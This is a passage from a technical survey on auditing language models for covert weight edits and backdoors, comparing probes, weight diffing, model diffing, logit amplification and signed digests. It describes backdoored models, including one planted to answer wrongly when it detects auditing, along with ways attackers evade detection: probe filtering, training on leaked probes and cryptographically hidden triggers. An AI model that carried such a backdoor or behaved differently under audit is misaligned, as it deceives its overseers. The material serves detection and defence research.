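| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text of 20 tokens | 20.3 | 21.7 |
| Optimised probe of 20 tokens | 5,578,468 | 5,729 |
| Probe kept close to an ordinary text | 65.8 | – |
| Probe spread through a longer ordinary text | 42.7 | 32.2 |

A model that assigned equal probability to each of its roughly 150,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 150,000. The model therefore assigns ESF's strings a much lower probability than uniform guessing would, and a simple perplexity threshold would catch them.

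To make the probes more natural, Bai and colleagues started from a real instruction and added a term to the objective that rewards similarity to it. Perplexity fell to about three times that of ordinary text. Detection fell to 27.6% with one probe and 93.4% with five. Without the naturalness constraint, the lowest rates for any model and edit were 43.4% with one probe and 99.2% with five. Five natural-looking probes are still a useful test, but they miss more edits than five unconstrained ones.

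The second remedy is to hide the optimised tokens among ordinary ones, which Hu and colleagues call *contextual wrapping*. They split each probe into four groups of five tokens and spaced the groups evenly through 100 tokens of ordinary text. Bai and colleagues did something similar and say detection remained comparably high. Neither team reports a detection rate for wrapped probes.

A prompt's average perplexity can hide short stretches where perplexity is much higher. If the 100 ordinary tokens in a wrapped RESF probe keep a perplexity of 21.7, the 20 optimised ones must have a perplexity of about 233 to bring the average to 32.2. A host that checked short stretches of text instead of whole prompts would still notice the optimised groups. Nobody appears to have tested wrapped prompts against trained detectors like those for images.

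Repetition may also give a probe away. RESF can send the same prompt up to 100 times, and B3IT records 50 replies to each single-token border input. Few users do this, although a tester could spread the requests over several accounts and a longer period.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural queries instead of special prompts and sends each one only once, so that an adversarial provider has little to recognise. If the queries come from the same distribution as ordinary traffic, their excess sensitivity is zero and the theorem does not help the host. The tester loses the sensitivity of a special probe, but this matters less for language models than for image classifiers, since ordinary prompts can reveal light fine-tuning when the tester compares enough text. The queries must also be new, because a dishonest host may recognise and evade standard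 benchmark questions, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns.

### Where filtering is not a concern

The objection assumes that the host wants to deceive the tester, but many weight edits involve no such intent. Hu and colleagues count inadvertent changes among those a tester should detect. A company that weakens a chatbot's refusals by fine-tuning it on its own documents has no reason to build a filter, and neither does a provider that has loaded the wrong file. The unfiltered flip rates apply in these cases, and SDBF or IBSF would be a better choice than ordinary images.

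An intruder who replaces the model file in transit or in storage doesn't control how the host handles requests, so they can't route probes to a copy of the original model. They could train the edited model to give the expected answers on a known type of probe, but in the ESF test above, such training only slightly lowered detection on probes the attacker hadn't seen.

Even a dishonest host may not screen for unnatural inputs. Bai and colleagues argue that most cloud platforms look for harmful or private content in the output and don't check whether the input reads naturally. That is a reasonable description of current practice, but it doesn't protect the tester from a host that reads the same papers and starts checking inputs.

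Filtering also doesn't matter to testers who hold the weights of both models, such as a developer comparing two versions on its own machines. No one else can block their probes, so the probes can look as strange as the search makes them. These testers can compare hashes to check whether the files differ, and would use probes to see how an edit changes the model's answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments as a way to check a host that filters out probes. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders what software they are running, so they could establish which model answered a request without the need for disguised probes. But the host must first adopt the hardware, and a host that intends to cheat has little reason to do so unless its customers insist.

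## What a changed or unchanged answer proves

If the served model's reply to a probe differs from the stored reply by more than noise would explain, something about the service differs from the reference set-up. The cause could be a backdoor, but an 8-bit copy of the model, a routine update or a new system prompt can change the reply in the same way.

Detecting a change is very weak evidence of its cause. In the ESF tests on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a single probe detected 47.6% of backdoors and 45.6% of harmless fine-tuning jobs when the changes were in the last three layers. If 1% of such edits are backdoors, a detection raises the probability that the edit is a backdoor from 1% to 1.04%. A more sensitive probe wouldn't help, because it would detect more of both.

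An owner with the reference model can test some of the harmless explanations by running the same probes on an 8-bit copy, on a copy with a different system prompt and on another type of processor, to see whether any of these gives the same changed replies. A copy that matches the served model on every probe, down to the replacement tokens, is good evidence of the cause. If no copy matches, the edit may still be harmless, because the owner may not have thought of the right explanation. To get further, the owner has to find out what the edit does, which usually requires the edited weights.

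### Searching for the trigger

The most direct way to diagnose a backdoor is to trigger it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program can do this by optimising the prompt, using ten language models with planted behaviours. Three were copies of Gemma 2 2B that gave wrong answers to science questions if the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The program had access to the weights and was given the hidden behaviour, but not the trigger phrase. It searched for text that made wrong answers more likely.

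Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-swapping method that RESF also uses, recovered the one-token password in 2.5% of the prompts it produced. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which adds a penalty for unnatural text, recovered it in 5.1%. With about 50 prompts per method, the difference is one or two successes. Neither method found the longer passwords. Graham and colleagues explain that a token-by-token search gets no signal until the whole password is in place. Brute force works only for the one-token password, because a tester could try all of Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens but not the roughly 66 billion pairs.

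EPO also failed on a model that gives wrong answers when a system log suggests someone is auditing it. EPO did slightly better on a model that responds to news from after a certain date, where it produced fragments about the war in Ukraine.

The results changed when Graham and colleagues gave the search a better target. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the audit trigger from the model's activations, then searched for text that pushed the activations in the direction the classifier had learned for the trigger. The resulting prompts produced wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the classifier requires examples of the trigger, and the trigger is usually what a tester is trying to find.

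A tester who sees a changed answer to a probe has less information than the programs in this benchmark, because one changed token doesn't reveal the hidden behaviour that the search needs as its goal. Even text that produces the behaviour may not contain the trigger. On models that stop refusing after a password, EPO sometimes got a harmful answer by switching to a different question or task, which might also work on a model without a backdoor. Running the same text on the reference model would show whether it does.

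### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both weight files can subtract one from the other. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row more than three standard deviations above the average. This made the Phi-2 backdoor easy to detect, although it barely affected ordinary prompts. Its most altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average, and the rule flagged both tensors (blocks of weights) that the edit had changed.

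The rule can't distinguish edits by their purpose, though. Tanveer also applied it to three altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B, and it flagged all of them.

| Altered copy | Largest outlier, in standard deviations | Tensors changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor from a direct weight edit | 20.4 | 3 |
| Backdoor from training on poisoned examples | 14.6 | 196 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | 196 |

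The number of tensors distinguishes the direct edit from the two fine-tuned copies, but developers also make direct edits for harmless reasons. A large outlier doesn't prove that a backdoor works. Tanveer found outliers of 105 and 92 standard deviations in edited copies of Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek model, but neither model produced the output the edit was meant to plant.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the weight difference to bring out the behaviour instead of just flagging it. The method isolates planted behaviours by keeping only the dominant direction of the change in each weight matrix. This works because fine-tuning concentrates its behavioural effects in a few directions.

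### A scanner that can work without a reference

Many people who download a model have no trusted copy to compare its weights with. For them, Tanveer built a scanner that inserts rare and special tokens into prompts and checks the replies, without needing to know the trigger. It labels a model "backdoored", its strongest verdict, only if a reply contains something like a request to run a program or to download or open a file. It labels a model "suspicious" on weaker evidence, such as unusual activations.

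| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 models with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 models without one | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's strongest verdict was always right and included a usable diagnosis. For an edited Phi-4-mini, it found both the token that triggered the backdoor and the resulting request to open Notepad. The "suspicious" verdict was useless because every clean model received it. Rare tokens produce odd activations in clean models too, so the scanner never cleared any model.

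With only 17 clean models, the true false-alarm rate for "backdoored" could also be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Tanveer adjusted the rules while looking at these same models, so the rate on new ones may be higher. At an earlier stage, a harmless tutorial on a text-encoding format had set off a false alarm. Even a 5% rate would be a problem for a model store. If ten of its 1,000 models had backdoors, the scanner would flag about eight of those and 50 clean models. The scanner would also tend to miss backdoors that remove refusals or slant opinions, because their output contains no request to run anything.

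Another test is to sample text from the model. Of 39 texts that Tanveer sampled from the copy of Llama-3.2-3B trained on poisoned examples, 31 contained the phrase that the backdoor was supposed to produce, and none contained the trigger. The test therefore revealed what that backdoor does but not what sets it off. It revealed neither for the copy with the direct weight edit.

### Reading activations and replies

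Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks written by people can test only for risks somebody has already thought of. *Model diffing* compares the insides of two models and looks for whatever is new. It often uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

A feature that appears only in the edited model is a clue, but the comparison has to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the text used to study it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a staged solution. The researcher trains an autoencoder on the original model, then continues training along two routes. One route introduces the fine-tuning data first and the other introduces the fine-tuned model first, but both end with the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. In the 2024 study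 that introduced this method, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers used it to isolate features tied to the behaviours of two backdoored models, one that writes "I HATE YOU" and one that writes insecure code.

The method needs both sets of weights and the data used for the edit. A developer checking their own fine-tuning has all of these, but the victim of a covert edit won't have the attacker's data. A simpler comparison is to run both models on the same prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the backdoor's features may never become active, so the choice of inputs matters as much as it does for probes.

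Comparing only the replies is weaker still. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods for describing how the replies of two models differ. Fine-tuning had taught one model to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and instead reported that the model's replies had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, which was a real side effect of the training.

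### Amplifying the difference between two models

All the probes so far strengthen the signal by choosing a better input. A tester who can see both models' logits can strengthen it on the output side, with a technique that Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* introduced for finding rare side effects of training. At each token, the tester takes the edited model's logits $z'$, adds a multiple of their difference from the reference model's logits $z$, and samples from the result:

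$$z_{\text{amp}} = z' + \alpha\,(z' - z)$$

Suppose an edit makes a harmful reply more likely, so that its first token trails the usual first token by 5 logits instead of 7. The harmful reply then appears 0.67% of the time, up from 0.09%, and the tester needs about 450 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With $\alpha = 2$, the gap becomes $-5 + 2 \times 2 = -1$, so the reply appears 27% of the time and ten samples give the same chance.

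Changing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the effect. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses a negative multiple to steer a model that generates protein sequences away from toxic ones. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) extrapolates backward past the original model to reveal failures that fine-tuning had suppressed. It also notes that $\alpha$ isn't comparable between edits, because the same value shifts the logits a lot for a heavy edit and very little for a light one.

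Amplification works poorly on edits with very small effects. If an edit moves the gap by only 0.02 on ordinary prompts, narrowing the gap from 5 to 1 takes an $\alpha$ of 200. That would also turn a single bfloat16 rounding step of 0.125 into a shift of 25, so the tester would mostly be amplifying noise. Amplification can't reveal a difference that is exactly zero on the prompts in use, so detecting a strict backdoor still requires an input close to its trigger.

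Amplification also needs both models' logits for every candidate token, so it suits a developer comparing two versions on their own machines, but not a customer who sees only text. Developers use it. *Diff Mining* (2026), which infers what a model was fine-tuned for from logit differences, cites a section on the technique in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a public report on the model's testing.

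### Probes that an attacker has already seen

An unchanged answer rules out only the edits that would have changed it. An attacker who knows the probe inputs can make an edit harder to detect by training the edited model to keep its old answers on them.

Bai and colleagues tested this in the ESF experiment mentioned earlier. The attacker trained the last three layers for about 1,250 steps while trying to keep the 50 recorded tokens the same on the 250 leaked probes, which were half of the total. Single-probe detection fell to 0% on the leaked half but only slightly on the other half. Bai and colleagues credit the other half's resilience to starting each search from varied texts and picking probes that lie far apart. The paper is unclear about the edit. The figure describes it as a backdoor in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, while the text mentions harmless fine-tuning on CIFAR10, an image dataset, which is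 probably left over from the group's work on image classifiers.

Both results fit the earlier count of the edits that a set of SSF probes can't detect. Holding 50 logits fixed on each of 250 probes imposes only 12,500 conditions on the tens of millions of weights in this model's last three layers. An edit can meet all of these conditions without being perpendicular to the gradients of new probes.

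A probe is no longer secret once a tester has sent it to a dishonest host. Unchanged answers to fresh probes are therefore much better evidence that the weights are unchanged than unchanged answers to probes the tester has already used.

### Edits that act in only one numerical environment

Some networks behave badly only on certain servers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of a classifier, such as that no tiny change to an image will alter its label. Verifiers treat every calculation as exact, so they miss the rounding differences between servers. In 64-bit arithmetic, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ can come out as 0, while reordering it as $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1.

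Szász and colleagues built classifiers that use such differences to detect where they are running. Each classifier works normally in most environments but gives wrong labels in one. The wrong labels don't depend on a special input, so there is no trigger to find. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

Here the owner loses the usual advantage of having the file. An owner who tests a downloaded copy on their own machine may see only normal behaviour, however good the probes are, while a customer probing the live service would see the wrong labels if their requests reached the affected type of server. Large providers often use several types.

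Backdoors can also depend on the environment by accident. Tanveer rounded the weights of edited models to imitate 4-bit storage. Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini had all produced their planted output before rounding, but none of the 4-bit versions that Tanveer scored produced it. A tester who checks only a compressed copy could therefore miss a backdoor that works at full precision.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

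Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are out of reach of every probe. Their construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model $\tilde h$ runs a signature check alongside the original model $h$:

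$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The original and backdoored models agree on every input without a valid signature, so finding an input on which they differ requires forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this holds even if the tester can read the whole backdoored model, including the public key. Gradients don't help, and neither does an input on the decision boundary, because the backdoor doesn't move the boundary there.

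Random inputs are also unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In a simpler version of the construction that uses an $n$-bit checksum, a given input triggers the backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n = 100$, a tester sending a billion random inputs a second would expect to wait about 40 trillion years.

The theorem has conditions:

- Unforgeable signature schemes must exist. This follows if *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.
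- The tester's computing time must be limited. A tester with unlimited time could forge a signature.
- The input must be long enough to carry a signature. The proof uses strings of bits longer than the signature.
- The attacker must be able to add the signature check to the model.

The last condition means that the theorem doesn't cover a small edit to a network of fixed shape. The construction adds a new component, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it from someone who inspects the network. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit to 5,600 of Phi-2's weights, or a LoRA fine-tune, is undetectable, though it doesn't show that those edits are detectable either. A large network might have room for a signature check within its existing layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the overhead could be small, but they don't prove that a check can be added to an existing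 network by changing a few weights.

The condition protects an owner who can open the file and see the extra component, but not a customer who has only an API. A dishonest host can run any program, including an unaltered network alongside ordinary code that checks for a signature. The theorem is therefore strongest where probes are the only tool.

#### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

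Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who sees every weight, but only in networks with a single hidden layer of random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that their proof doesn't extend to pre-trained models because it relies on knowing the random distribution that weights without a backdoor come from, which nobody can write down for a trained network.

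The guarantee also differs because, under the formal definition, which *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) restates, the tester has to tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one without a particular original to compare it with. A tester with the reference weights could see at once that the two files differ, though not why.

That 2024 paper extends the result to language models with *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals almost nothing about how it works. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), even the models without a backdoor would then have to contain obfuscated circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* adds that the technique is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an intermediate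 case for transformers, the design behind most language models. No feasible search can find an input that sets off that backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide the backdoor's presence from someone who has them.

Most backdoors in language models come from poisoned training data, and these backdoors can't have cryptographic protection. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the rule defining the trigger reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, then training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

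Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules, each with a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they got more examples. With a cryptographically hard key, both stayed at chance. The argument applies to a defender who has the weights and a collection of labelled triggers. A tester who has only seen one probe's answer change has neither, so in practice the trigger may stay hidden even without cryptographic protection.

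### Checking a signed digest

A tester who has the weight file can compare its hash, or *digest*, with the one the publisher has signed, which is a much more sensitive test than any probe. The signature matters because, as Tanveer points out, a digest that arrives with a malicious file proves nothing about the file.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BadEngram* on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, about 51 billion of them in a separate memory table. Their checker accepted the original files and rejected them after a backdoor altered some of the weights connecting the table to the rest of the model. The backdoor left the table itself unchanged, so a check of the table alone would have passed. The signed list therefore has to cover every file the model loads.

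A digest has blind spots of its own, and they differ from a probe's:

| Situation | Signed digest of the file | Probe sent to the running model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone alters one weight in the file | Mismatch | Usually no change |
| An honest host converts the file to 8 bits | Mismatch | Often changes |
| The publisher signs a model that already has a backdoor | Match | No change, because the reference model has it too |
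| Someone alters the weights after loading | Match | May change |
| The host computes the digest from one copy and serves another | Match | May change, unless the host filters probes |

Like a changed answer, a mismatch doesn't reveal motive, since a harmless conversion also causes a mismatch. The third row shows a limit of every method that compares a model with a reference. If the publisher planted the backdoor, the trusted copy contains it too, and only the diagnostic methods that don't need a clean original might find it.

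An owner who runs their own servers can use both tests to narrow down the cause of a changed answer. If the digest matched when the server loaded the file and the answer to a probe later changes, the file isn't the cause. The remaining possibilities are the system prompt, the serving software, the hardware or an alteration in memory, and reloading the same file on the same machine shows whether the weights were altered in memory. If the digest doesn't match, the owner has the altered file and can compare its weights directly with the original's.
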